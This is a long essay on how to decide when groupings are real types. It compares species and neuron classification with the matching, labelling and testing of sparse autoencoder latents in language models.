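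Giraffes are a recent test of these policies. For decades most zoologists recognised one species, usually with nine subspecies that differ in coat pattern and range. In 2016 Fennessy and colleagues analysed DNA from 190 giraffes and found four groups that seemed to have exchanged few genes for a long time. They proposed treating these groups as four species: the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffes. Critics replied that the number of species depended on the species concept used and that genetic differences alone were not enough.

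In 2020, Petzold and Hassanin compared several methods of species delimitation using genetic data and argued instead for three giraffe species, with the reticulated giraffe included in the northern one. They took into account that some of their methods, those based on the multispecies coalescent, tend to divide populations into too many species.

In 2024, Kargopoulos and colleagues measured more than 500 giraffe skulls in three dimensions and found that the four genetic groups also differed in skull shape, particularly in the males' horn-like ossicones. In August 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which maintains the Red List of threatened species, recognised four giraffe species. Its specialists had reviewed the genetic studies, the work on skulls and other bones, and the rivers, rift valleys and dry regions that could have kept the populations apart.

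The criteria did not all give the same result. Giraffes from different groups have interbred in zoos, so a strict test of whether they can interbreed would support fewer species. But hybrids seem uncommon in the wild, even in Kenya, where three of the four species live fairly close together. The IUCN's decision falls between the two policies because the IUCN required more than one line of evidence but not all of them. Seven smaller groups within the four species remain subspecies, although genetic data can distinguish many of them too.

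Reclassifying the same giraffes into more than one species has practical effects. The single species had roughly 140,000 members, while the northern giraffe alone has about 7,000. A critic of taxonomic inflation might point out that conservationists had an interest in the result. But the skulls add evidence to the genetic analysis, so this split is better supported than one based on a coalescent model alone.

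The two policies also help show where the disagreement about neurons lies. Families such as Sst and Pvalb would count as types under both, because genes, shape and firing all separate them. Under congruence, a neuroscientist would stop dividing at about that level in much of the cortex, except for cases such as chandelier cells. Under cumulation, clusters that pass the spacing test would also count as types, and so might the four electrical groups in human tissue. Supertypes and the 28 joint types fall in between, because they have some support from shape, firing and wiring but few clear gaps.

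Neuroscientists can therefore agree on most of the evidence and still describe it differently. In *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex*, Callaway, Dong and colleagues (2021) wrote that combining genetic, anatomical and electrical data demonstrated the "biological validity" of neuron types. Five of them, Scala, Kobak, Berens, Tolias and Zeng, had also signed the paper that concluded that cortical types do not always form discrete entities. The two statements are compatible if the first is about families and the shared genetic basis of neurons' properties, and the second is about the t-types within a family. The dispute is mainly about those t-types, and whether a place on a gradient is enough to make a group of cells a type.

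## Measuring the same features in several ways

Genes, shape and firing together support neuron families such as Sst and Pvalb. Interpretability researchers would like similar support for their latents, but a latent exists only inside the SAE that defines it, so finding a second way to measure it is harder than it is for a cell.

A latent could be measured in five main ways. The direction it adds to the reconstruction is the easiest to compare, but training fits that direction, so it is most like the transcript counts used to produce the cell clusters. The inputs that activate a latent are like the patterns of light that make a ganglion cell fire. Its effect on the model's output, which researchers measure by removing the latent or adding more of it, is most like a neuron's wiring. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a concept chosen in advance, is more like a stain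 for a known marker gene. A latent that reappears in a separately trained language model is like a cell type that is also found in a second animal.

### Three kinds of similarity

Suvorikova and colleagues define a similarity score for each of the first three candidates. Each score compares latent j in one SAE with latent k in another SAE trained at the same place in the same model.

Decoder similarity is the cosine similarity between the directions that the two latents add. Activation similarity compares their strengths, h_j and h_k, on the same inputs:

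ρ = E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²] E[h_k²])

Here E is an average over a large sample of text. The score is 1 if the two latents' strengths are always proportional, and 0 if the latents are never active together. Causal similarity has the same form, but replaces each latent's strength with the change in the model's output when researchers remove that latent's contribution. It is 1 if the two removals always change the output in the same way and −1 if they always change it in opposite ways.

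Decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose that a feature always lies along one direction and varies in strength from 0 to 4. One latent could represent it at strengths up to 2, and another at strengths above 2. Both add the same direction, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0. Now suppose that two perpendicular directions always occur together at equal strength, and each has its own latent. The decoder similarity is then 0 and the activation similarity is 1. Someone who compared directions would merge the first pair and keep the second pair apart, while someone who compared activations would do the opposite.

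Trained SAEs are unlikely to contain either case in its pure form. Strengthening an ordinary ReLU latent's own direction can't switch it off, and the sparsity penalty would favour a single latent for two directions that always occur together. But feature splitting can produce a milder version of the first case, in which narrow latents add similar directions on different inputs.

Two latents with similar directions can also affect the output differently. Their directions may share a large component that the later layers ignore and differ only in a small component that those layers use. Suvorikova and colleagues give a construction in which two such latents can have opposite effects on the output, even when their directions have a similarity of 0.98.

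### Matching one latent to several

A one-to-one matching cannot record that one latent corresponds to two. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore use a transport plan, a standard tool for finding the most efficient way to move material from one set of places to another. Each latent gets mass in proportion to its average squared activation, and the masses in each SAE add up to 1. The plan moves all the mass from the first SAE's latents to the second's with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for moving one unit between two latents is 2(1 − ρ), which is zero if their activity matches perfectly.

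Suppose the second SAE splits a latent into two narrower ones, which account for 70 and 30 per cent of its squared activation. The plan sends 70 per cent of the old latent's mass to the first and 30 per cent to the second. Their activation similarities to the old latent are √0.7 and √0.3, or about 0.84 and 0.55. A researcher who required a similarity of at least 0.7 would match the larger piece to the old latent and report the smaller one as new.

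Absorption gives a different pattern. In the earlier example, "begins with S" occurred alone in 30 per cent of inputs and together with "short" in another 10 per cent. If the first SAE has separate latents and the second has an absorbing one, the plan looks like this:

| | To "begins with S, except *short*" | To "short", including the S direction |
|---|---|---|
| From "begins with S" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
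| From "short" | 0 | 0.2 |

A quarter of the general latent's mass goes to the absorbing latent, matching the share of activity that the general latent lost. The absorbing latent receives mass from two sources, whereas each piece of a simple split receives mass from only one. This works well when there are no other latents, but in a full SAE the same mass could go to any of thousands. The result also depends on the similarity measure, because a plan based on effects can treat the same absorption differently from one based on activity.

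Suvorikova and colleagues applied the method to four small language models: TinyStories-1M, TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M. For each combination of model and width, they trained five SAEs that differed only in the seed, and they based the costs on activation similarity. In the three larger models, most of the disagreement between seeds came from weaker latents. The strongest latents, at most 16 in each SAE, carried half of the mass but accounted for only 16 to 29 per cent of the cost. The weakest latents carried a tenth of the mass and accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the cost. Many of the strong latents were active on punctuation and common function words, so the latents that match best across seeds may be the ones safety researchers care about least.

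Agreement can also depend on the text. In TinyStories-1M, the average cost was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families, and all ten pairs of SAEs agreed less on the family stories. The larger models showed no consistent difference. When Suvorikova and colleagues used ten seeds at the smaller width, the results for all three models were compatible with no difference.

One pair of latents shows why a correspondence may need two numbers. Both were most active on words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories, almost 99 per cent of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only 55 per cent of the mass the second received. So the first latent looks more like a part of the second than a copy of it.

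The experiments on TinyStories-1M also compared latents by both direction and activity. Only about 1 per cent of latents had a counterpart with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, but about 30 per cent had one with an activation similarity that high. The gap is partly due to chance similarity between activations. These SAEs had 64 latents, 16 of them active at a time, and two unrelated latents that are each active a quarter of the time at constant strength have an activation similarity of 0.25. When Suvorikova and colleagues used ordinary correlation, which removes this baseline, the average similarity of matched latents fell from 0.57 to 0.48, compared with 0.41 for directions. The two measures therefore differ less than the counts of matched latents suggest.

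Another weakness of the method is that it smooths the plan, which spreads some mass to poor matches. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared each SAE with itself, the GPT-2 and TinyStories-33M SAEs kept 73 to 81 per cent of their mass in place at the main setting, but the Pythia SAEs kept less than 30 per cent. For Pythia, the fraction of mass that moves from one latent to another is therefore hard to interpret. The framework defines causal similarity, but the experiments did not measure it, so they cannot show whether latents with matching activity do the same thing in the model.

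### Words that begin with S

Testing a latent against something outside the SAE is easier if the right answer is known. First letters are a good case, since "short" clearly begins with S. David Chanin and colleagues used first letters to look for absorption in language models in *A is for Absorption* (NeurIPS 2025).

They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They recorded the activation at that word and trained a probe for each letter, keeping a fifth of the words for testing. They then searched Google DeepMind's published SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

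Most letters had one or two obvious candidate latents, but no SAE matched the accuracy of the probes. In SAEs that allowed few latents to be active at once, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words. In SAEs that allowed many, they missed fewer words but were also active on words that began with other letters.

One "begins with S" latent had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no false positives or false negatives. It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for variants of "short" was active instead. Its direction had a similarity of 0.12 to the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it added roughly as much of the S direction as the main latent usually did.

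Chanin and colleagues then tested which latents the model relied on. Removing the "short" latent lowered the output score for S, relative to the other letters, by more than 6 points, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The large effect disappeared when they repeated the test with the probe's direction removed from the "short" latent. The model was therefore using the part of the latent along the S direction, not other information about the word.

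Some concepts split in an orderly way, so Chanin and colleagues did not count every missed word as absorption. In one SAE, the letter L had one latent for lower case and another for capitals. Using both latents in a classifier instead of one raised its F1 score by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01. They treated a latent as part of a split if it raised the score by more than 0.03. They recorded absorption only if the probe recognised the word, all the split latents were inactive, and one other latent with some similarity to the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

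The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. It varied considerably from letter to letter and showed no obvious pattern across layers. Absorption also appeared in every other SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including some they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The result for width is a problem for splitters, who hope that a wider SAE describes the same features in more detail, because a wider SAE has more room for specific latents, and each of these can take cases away from a general one.

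The true rates are probably higher, because the test misses cases in which several latents share the absorption or the main latent stays weakly active. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so removing a latent at the word itself no longer affects the answer.

In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that the model gave by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and raising the latent for a different letter to its usual level. This worked best in layers 7 to 9, with the narrower SAEs and with about 75 to 150 latents active at once. The best SAEs often shifted the answer substantially towards the new letter on average, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Here, the SAEs whose latents were best at detecting letters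 also tended to have the latents that worked best for editing.

### What the probe assumes

A latent that doesn't match a probe may still be right, because the probe also depends on assumptions, including the concept someone chose in advance. A probe for first letters would never have led Bricken and colleagues to the latent for base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, because nobody had thought of that category. If a model sorted words by a property that people have no name for, a probe for letters might still work fairly well, and the latents would look like failed letter detectors.

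A linear probe also finds a single direction, and it may construct one from unrelated parts. If a model stored every word along its own perpendicular direction and had no general feature for S, a probe could still detect S by adding up the directions of all the words that begin with it. With N such words, the probe's direction would have a similarity of 1/√N to each of them. For 70 words this is 0.12, the same as for the "short" latent, so that similarity is weak evidence that the latent had absorbed a general feature. The removal experiment is stronger evidence, because it shows that later layers read the letter along the probe's direction. One latent is also active on most S words, which makes it less likely that the model stores only separate words.

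Most concepts are also hard to label. We can identify words that begin with S by their spelling, but people have to judge which passages are deceptive, and those passages may also differ from the others in topic or tone. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, controlled the overlap between concepts by generating sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Probes recovered these concepts better than SAEs did, but most methods, including probes, got worse when the correlation between two concepts in the training sentences rose above about 0.5.

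Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. Refusal is then decodable at that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it, because an earlier layer could have caused both the activations and the refusal.

### Whether a label predicts an effect

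Most labels are based on the text that activates a latent. Several recent experiments have tested whether that text also predicts what happens when someone changes the latent.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They gave each latent a list of the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output, rather than a label in words. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly boosted the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely a listed token became.

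Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have the reverse. Latents in between mostly scored low on both. An early latent for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Boosting it either had no visible effect or made the model repeat the word "school". A late latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With a moderate boost, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

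Selecting latents by output score roughly doubled the number of listed tokens in the generated text, from 0.5 or 0.6 per passage to between 1.1 and 1.4. On a benchmark for steering, which means pushing a model towards a concept by changing its activations, the selection raised the score at one layer of Gemma 2 9B from 0.29 to 0.55. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.08. The token lists are a crude substitute for labels, especially in early layers, where a direction has many more layers to pass through before the output. Ordinary labels may also miss a latent's effect on the output, since someone who looked only at the tokens that activate the "hair" latent might not have mentioned hair.

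Guo, Li and Chen (2026) report a larger mismatch in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, which covers eleven tasks and four pairs of SAEs and language models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. For each latent, they fitted a linear probe to the relation between its activation and the probability of the model's answer, then used the probe to predict the effect of removing the latent. Among removals that had any effect, the probe correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases. Predictions from the model's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the latent's activation, were right in 91 to 97 per cent.

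The probe did worse than a coin toss, apparently in part because it read only the last token of the prompt and so predicted no change when a latent was active only on earlier tokens. Guo and colleagues give an illustration they chose afterwards, the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a statistical test had ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, which means this latent had been suppressing the answer.

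They also prove that no choice of statistic avoids this problem. Ordinary text moves activations in only some directions, so observing it cannot show how the output would respond to a push in any other direction. Each group in their evaluation had at most 11 prompts, so its activations could differ along at most ten directions, out of hundreds or thousands. Almost all of a typical steering push lay outside those directions. More prompts would cover more of the space, but to learn the effect of a change, a researcher would still have to make the change or calculate its effect from the model.

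Changing a latent can also affect concepts that its label leaves out. In Mueller and colleagues' generated sentences, most latents were associated with only one concept, although each concept was spread over at least ten latents. Steering with one of these latents still changed unrelated concepts. The ratio of the change in the intended concept to the total change in the unrelated ones averaged 0.30 for standard SAEs on Pythia 70M and 0.25 on Gemma 2 2B. The total covers several concepts, so the intended one may still have changed more than any other. The side effects were at least predictable, since steering with two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

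A label can accurately describe the text that activates a feature and still be misleading about what steering with that feature does. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied latents labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because of the passages that activated them most. Steering with the Qwen3 1.7B latent eventually made the model write in a contemplative voice, and steering with the Gemma 2 2B latent made it write as a collective "we", neither of which anyone would have expected from the label.

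The two kinds of evidence do sometimes agree. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers edited a driving model's input images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs and pedestrians. The latents that responded most to these edits also tended to change the car's braking in the expected way when the researchers increased them directly. But the comparison included only the most responsive latents, and a driving model has a much narrower range of outputs than a language model, so its latents can have fewer unexpected effects.

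A label may be correct even when a test of it fails. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that removing a single latent rarely changed the behaviour that researchers had linked to it. If a feature is split across several latents, the remaining ones can still produce the behaviour. Adding more of a latent avoids this problem, but it can push activations beyond anything the model normally produces. A splitter may therefore need to remove one narrow latent to test whether it is necessary, while a lumper may need to remove a whole family of latents to test whether the broader feature is.

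### How independent the measurements are

A latent's direction and its activation rule come from the same training run, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between a neuron's genes and its wiring. In absorption, for example, one latent's direction changes together with another's activity, so the two measurements seem to confirm each other.

Effects on the output bring in the later layers of the model, which the usual SAE objective ignores. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes the same point when it calls for an intervention instead of "another measurement of the same representation". But an intervention can still depend heavily on the SAE. If the output responds to changes in the activation in a fixed, linear way, Suvorikova and colleagues prove that

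causal similarity = activation similarity × similarity of the directions' effects

Two latents that are never active together therefore have a causal similarity of 0, even if their directions have identical effects. When two latents match in both activity and causal similarity, part of the agreement follows from the formula. Only the formula's second factor depends on the later layers.

Steering removes the first factor because the researcher sets the strength. Within one SAE, the best two tests are therefore probably to examine which text activates a latent and to measure the effect of adding a fixed amount of its direction to unrelated prompts. The researcher should also use more than one kind of prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a latent can make a coherent contribution without promoting the same tokens everywhere, so a single prompt could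 make a consistent latent look erratic.

The first-letter experiment has a better pair of measurements, a probe whose labels came from spelling and the letter that the model gave. Neither came from an SAE, and the "begins with S" latent disagreed with both on "short". Among the tests available for features, this is the closest to comparing a neuron's genes with its wiring. The probe and the answer both depend on the model's activations, as they must to concern the same feature. The main limitation is that the method works only for concepts that someone has thought of and can label reliably.

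A second language model provides another independent check, because an accident in one model's weights is unlikely to recur in the other. Bricken and colleagues matched latents across two models by their activity, which leaves open whether the matched latents had the same effect. Latents labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in Qwen and Gemma suggest that they might not, because their effects differed, although nobody had trained those two models to be comparable. A stronger test would be to match latents by activity in two models that differ only in the seed, then steer with each latent and compare the results. Both SAEs would still share a training objective.

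### Looking for a spacing test

In the retina, spacing can expose a wrongly split type, because cells in one half are still rarely found close to cells in the other. In a neural network, one could similarly look for pairs of latents that are active on the same input less often than chance would predict. Two unrelated latents that are each active on 1 per cent of tokens should both be active on about one token in 10,000. If they are never active together, they could be two halves of one feature. Bhalla and colleagues used patterns of this kind to reassemble known shapes from their pieces in artificial data.

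An SAE itself canCause latents to be active together less often. The sparsity penalty discourages two latents from being active where one would do, and a TopK SAE limits how many can be active at once. Features can also exclude each other because of what they mean. For example, "Monday" and "Tuesday" rarely apply to the same word, but few people would call them one feature. Researchers could estimate how much of the exclusion comes from the SAE by training it on artificial activations whose features occur independently, then measuring how rarely its latents are active together.

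The positions of latents in activation space are a less promising substitute. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a moderate correlation, of magnitude about 0.44, between how crowded a latent's direction is and how easily researchers can steer with it. This connects geometry to behaviour, but training an SAE determines where its latents point, so their positions are not independent of the method that found them in the way that a neuron's position is independent of sequencing.

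Whether latents can replace each other may be a better test of whether to lump them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three latents that could replace each other even though their directions were nearly perpendicular. Suppressing any one of them left the model able to do unrelated tasks, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced its answers to placeholder text. These effects suggest that the latents have the same function, which comparing their directions would have missed. However, suppressing three latents also disturbs the activation more than suppressing one, by a factor of about 1.7 if the directions are perpendicular and each changes by the same amount. The three count as one unit only if an equally large change in random directions does less damage.

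## How types are named and how experts disagree

Neuroscientists can agree on every measurement of a cell and still give it different names. DeFelipe, López-Cruz and colleagues (2013), in *New insights into the classification and nomenclature of cortical GABAergic interneurons*, measured how often this happens. They showed 42 specialists pictures of 320 inhibitory neurons from the cortex of six mammal species. For each neuron, the specialists chose a name from a list of nine or supplied their own, and answered five simpler questions, such as whether the axon stayed mostly within one cortical layer.

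### Forty-two experts and 320 neurons

On the simpler questions, two experts gave the same answer more than 70 per cent of the time. They chose the same name less than half the time. Some agreement happens by chance, so DeFelipe and colleagues also used measures of this form:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The corrected score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most when one answer is very common. When the experts judged whether the picture showed enough of the axon to classify the cell, their raw agreement was the highest for any question, but their corrected score was the lowest. They said yes more than 90 per cent of the time, and two people who each said yes to a random 92 per cent of the cells would agree on about 85 per cent of all the cells.

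The name "chandelier" had the highest corrected agreement. The ends of a chandelier cell's axon form short vertical rows that look like candlesticks, so the type is easy to recognise. Agreement was also good for Martinotti cells, but poor for arcade cells, for "common basket" and "large basket" cells, and for "common type", a new name for cells with no striking shape. Unfortunately, the experts used "common type" and the two basket names more than any others.

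DeFelipe and colleagues then tested the effect of lumping. Merging two names can never reduce raw agreement, because experts who disagreed only about those two names now agree. Corrected agreement, however, rose when the team merged "common type", "common basket" and "large basket", and fell when they merged Martinotti or chandelier cells with other types. This test is a good way to find boundaries that experts can't apply consistently, but it can't show whether the cells themselves differ, because a real boundary might depend on something the pictures did not show.

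Some experts also disagreed with themselves. The team had scanned 79 of the pictures from published papers, and several authors gave their own cells different names from the ones they had published. *Classification of GABAergic interneurons by leading neuroscientists* (Mihaljević, Benavides-Piccione and colleagues, 2019) compared four experts' old and new names for 104 other cells and found that 91 matched. That is a high figure, but the comparison covered only four familiar types and accepted any of three names as a match for "basket". Authors probably also had more information when they first named their cells, such as recordings of electrical activity.

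Mihaljević and colleagues also found that ten of the survey's 320 neurons had appeared upside down, which could make a Martinotti cell's climbing axon look like the descending axon of a horse-tail cell. Ten neurons are too few to explain most of the disagreement. A better explanation is that the experts had different definitions in mind. The experts, including six who did not finish the survey, supplied 269 alternative names, 163 of them without a definition. One expert put 38 neurons in a type with neither a name nor a definition.

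Researchers sometimes use the same name for different kinds of neuron. Some call a neuron a "double bouquet cell" because its dendrites form two tufts, and others because its axon forms long vertical bundles. *Towards a supervised classification of neocortical interneuron morphologies* (2018) notes that one scheme divides basket cells into large, nest and small, while another has only large and common. A cell called a "large basket cell" in one paper may therefore not be called that in another.

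Better definitions would not help classify cells that really are intermediate. Battaglia, Karagiannis and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond the frontiers of neuronal types*, gave each cell a degree of membership in several types instead of a single name. They analysed 43 properties of 200 rat neurons with a method related to k-means. Each cell's memberships add up to 1, so a neuron might be 0.6 one type and 0.4 another. The method recovered four familiar types of inhibitory neuron, a group of excitatory cells and a group of unusual cells that the team called "UFO". It also identified "edge cells" with traits of more than one type. Graded membership shows how uncertain a cell's name is, but the number of types still depends on how much overlap the analyst allows between groups. Allowing more overlap gives fewer groups.

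### Naming rules and their costs

In *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020) used electron-microscope images to reconstruct about 25,000 neurons and their connections in part of one fruit fly's brain, which they called the hemibrain. They grouped the neurons first by the bundle of fibres through which each cell body connects to the rest of the brain, then by shape, and then by connections. They named 22,594 neurons and counted 5,229 types by shape, or 5,609 if neurons with the same shape but different connections count as separate types. Earlier papers had described fewer than a fifth of the types they found. More than 2,000 types had only one member, partly because the images covered little of the left side of the brain.

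When Scheffer and colleagues were not convinced that two groups were the same type, they split them, because they thought a wrong split would be easier to correct than a wrong merge. If Type 1 and Type 2 turn out to be one type, researchers can call both Type 1 and publish a lookup table for the old names. Earlier studies of Type 2 can then be read as studies of part of Type 1. But if a single type turns out to be two, nobody can tell which of them the earlier studies examined.

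This argument for splitting is strongest when papers report only the name of a type. If a paper also lists the individual neurons, later researchers can sort them again whether the first team lumped or split too much. Anyone who works directly with the hemibrain data can do this because every neuron has its own entry, but someone who records from a different fly usually can't. The drawback of splitting is that the catalogue probably starts with too many types, and readers may mistake a cautious count for a discovery. The extra types remain until somebody merges them.

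Scheffer and colleagues had several other rules for keeping names traceable:

- A retired number is never given to another type.
- If two types share an old name, one of them gets a new name, and a notes field records the old one. "R1" had meant both a light receptor and a neuron in the centre of the brain, so the second became "ER1".
- An uncertain match goes in the notes. Two types looked like known neurons that release octopamine, a signalling chemical in insects. The team gave them the neutral names SMP143 and SMP149 and listed them as "candidates".
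- Old versions of the data stay online, so that others can repeat earlier analyses.

*A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types* (Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues, 2020) proposed a scheme for the cortex of all mammals. The scheme has several levels, so lumpers can use the upper ones and splitters the lower ones. It also gives each cell a probability of belonging to each type. Every cluster would get a unique identifier, and clusters that proved reliable would also get an official name and a list of aliases, as genes do.

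Yuste and colleagues think that a hierarchy gives lumpers and splitters an objective framework for their dispute. It lets both groups use one catalogue, but it doesn't determine which level an experimenter should use. Using probabilities would also require neuroscientists to agree first on a statistical definition of a type. Yuste and colleagues also accept that the relations between types may be too complex for a simple tree, and they want a committee of experts to maintain the scheme.

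The mouse atlas distinguishes its finer groups mainly by number. Numbers don't imply a function that nobody has tested, but they are hard to remember, and a reader can't tell from them whether clusters 3 and 4 are nearly identical or quite different. Names based on genes are easier to use, but they can mislead. Yuste and colleagues point out that sequencing does not always detect the best marker gene in every cell of a cluster, and that the gene may not mark the same type in another species.

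### Good and bad microglia

Names that describe a function are the easiest to remember and can do the most harm. A well-known example comes from microglia, the brain's resident immune cells. For years many researchers divided active microglia into M1 and M2. *The Kaleidoscope of Microglial Phenotypes* explains that these labels came from work on macrophages, immune cells found throughout the body. M1 cells release signals that promote inflammation, while M2 cells calm it, clear debris and help repair tissue. Researchers assumed that microglia first took the M1 form to deal with damage and then the M2 form to repair it.

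The two names encouraged people to think of microglia as bad or good. But *Microglial Drivers of Alzheimer's Disease Pathology* reports that single-cell measurements of gene expression often find markers of both types in the same cell. Such a cell fits neither name, and its markers do not show whether it is harming or repairing the tissue around it.

An older pair of names for microglia, "resting" and "activated", had a similar history. Researchers introduced them in the 1970s to describe how the cells looked in stained tissue from healthy and damaged brains. In 2005, other researchers watched microglia through the skulls of living mice and saw that the "resting" cells constantly moved their branches and surveyed the tissue around them. The names had described the cells' appearance reasonably well, but it was a mistake to infer from "resting" that the cells were doing nothing.

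In 2022, Paolicelli, Sierra and a large group of other specialists advised against both pairs of names in *Microglia states and nomenclature*, after collecting opinions through a questionnaire and two meetings. They objected that such names imply functions and push researchers to fit new observations into old categories. They also worried about the many new names for clusters found by sequencing, which often suggest a function that nobody has measured.

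This advice has proved difficult to follow. A 2025 review, *Microglia/Macrophages in Autoimmune Demyelinating Encephalomyelitis (Multiple Sclerosis/Neuromyelitis Optica)*, suggests "surveying", "reactive" and "disease-associated" microglia as replacements. The first two still describe what the cells are thought to be doing. "Disease-associated" is safer because it describes where researchers found the cells, although a careless reader might think the cells cause the disease. *Microglial Labeling in Mouse Spinal Cord Injury*, from 2026, notes that researchers still often sort microglia into "resting" and "activated".

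### Types and states

M1 and M2 also sound like two types of cell, but they are at most two states of one type. A type is a lasting identity, while a state is a condition a cell can enter and leave. A skin cell and a neuron are different types, but a neuron that has just fired and one that has been quiet for an hour may differ only in state.

Sequencing usually measures a cell once, so it can't show directly whether a pattern of gene expression will last. The Transmitter illustrates this with a children's story about a minnow and a tadpole who both think they are fish until the tadpole grows legs. Someone who sorted them by appearance on the first day would have put them together. According to unpublished work the article mentions, clustering can pick out neurons in the middle of a seizure. An analyst who didn't know about the seizure might make the opposite mistake and report them as a new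 type.

To tell a type from a state, researchers can follow cells over time or change their surroundings and see whether the difference disappears. This doesn't always give a clear answer, because some states last a long time. For example, experience can cause lasting changes in how a mature neuron regulates its genes. The Transmitter points out that the microglia specialists made the mistake they were warning about when they described gene expression in neurons as "fixed and terminally differentiated".

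In *Identity crisis*, Yang, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) drastically changed the surroundings of neurons by taking cells from the cortex of newborn mice and growing them in a dish for 14 days. They then sequenced the cells and tried to label them using data from the brains of mice aged 8, 14, 17 and 21 days. Eight automatic methods each assigned a label to every cell, and the majority label was used. Yang and colleagues trusted a cluster if more than 70 per cent of its cells had labels supported by at least six methods.

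For subclasses, such as Sst and Pvalb, the 14-day-old brains gave the best match, with 80 per cent of the cultured cells in trusted clusters. The methods agreed less often on finer types, so Yang and colleagues used subclasses for the rest of the analysis. Two groups of neurons, one excitatory and one inhibitory, did not match any subclass well.

Inhibitory neurons kept their identity in the dish better than excitatory ones did. Yang and colleagues compared the 30 best marker genes for each subclass in the dish with the 30 best in the brain. Their overlap scores imply that inhibitory subclasses shared about 11 to 17 of the 30, while most excitatory subclasses shared about 4 to 13. Many of the other differences involved genes for metabolism and protein production. These differences probably reflect conditions in the dish, so they belong to the cells' state.

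The broad labels therefore seem to describe something that survives a large change in conditions, as a type should. The result for finer labels is harder to interpret, because the methods were also somewhat less accurate at that level when Yang and colleagues tested them on brain cells with known labels. Culture therefore can't be the whole reason for the disagreement. The cultured cells had lower-quality sequencing data too. All eight methods learned from the same reference data, so they could all agree on a wrong label.

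### Language models as labellers

Interpretability researchers also rely on agreement between automatic methods, because language models usually both write feature labels and score them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an older simulation test. GPT-4 writes an explanation from five of the 20 text fragments that activate a latent most strongly. GPT-3.5 then uses the explanation to predict the latent's activations in ten other fragments, five that activate it strongly and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

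Many recent papers use detection instead. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the version from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations. The score is the share of unseen passages that the language model classifies correctly.

Researchers sometimes conclude too much from a high score. In *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), Llama 3 reads a new passage that activates a latent and judges whether it fits the passages that activate the latent most. The paper takes a high score to mean that the latent represents "a single, coherent concept". But if every test passage activates the latent, a judge that always answers yes gets a perfect score. Adding passages that do not activate the latent would fix this.

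The choice of inactive passages is particularly important for lumping and splitting. Suppose one latent responds to contracts and a neighbouring one to court judgments. The label "legal text" would score well for either latent if the inactive passages came from recipes and football reports. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder test that includes passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. "Legal text" would fail this test. If no label could pass it, there would be little reason to give the two latents different names. A Qwen model and a Mistral model write the labels, and each tests the other's.

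Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, borrowed a method from the social sciences, where several people often code the same interview independently. Three automatic labellers each described 16,384 latents, and three scores measured how good each description was. Kim and colleagues say the labellers often contradict one another about the same latent. Their software displays the disagreements so that a person can decide what went wrong. The labels may have missed a pattern in spelling or a shared topic or tone, or the latent may have no coherent pattern.

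Kim and colleagues also look for pairs of latents that divide one concept arbitrarily, such as two latents that each respond to a random half of mathematical vocabulary. Each latent looks fine by itself, and "mathematical terms" would be a reasonable label for both, so they compare similar latents before they assess any labels. They accept that agreement between labellers is only a substitute for the right answer, because the labellers may share the same biases.

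People agree fairly well when they only have to judge a label. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently rated the plausibility of interpretations of 40 latents, and agreed on whether to accept them in 92.5 per cent of cases. When they had to assign the latents to named categories of relation, agreement fell to 70 per cent. The chance-corrected score was 0.58, which implies that they would have agreed on about 29 per cent by chance.

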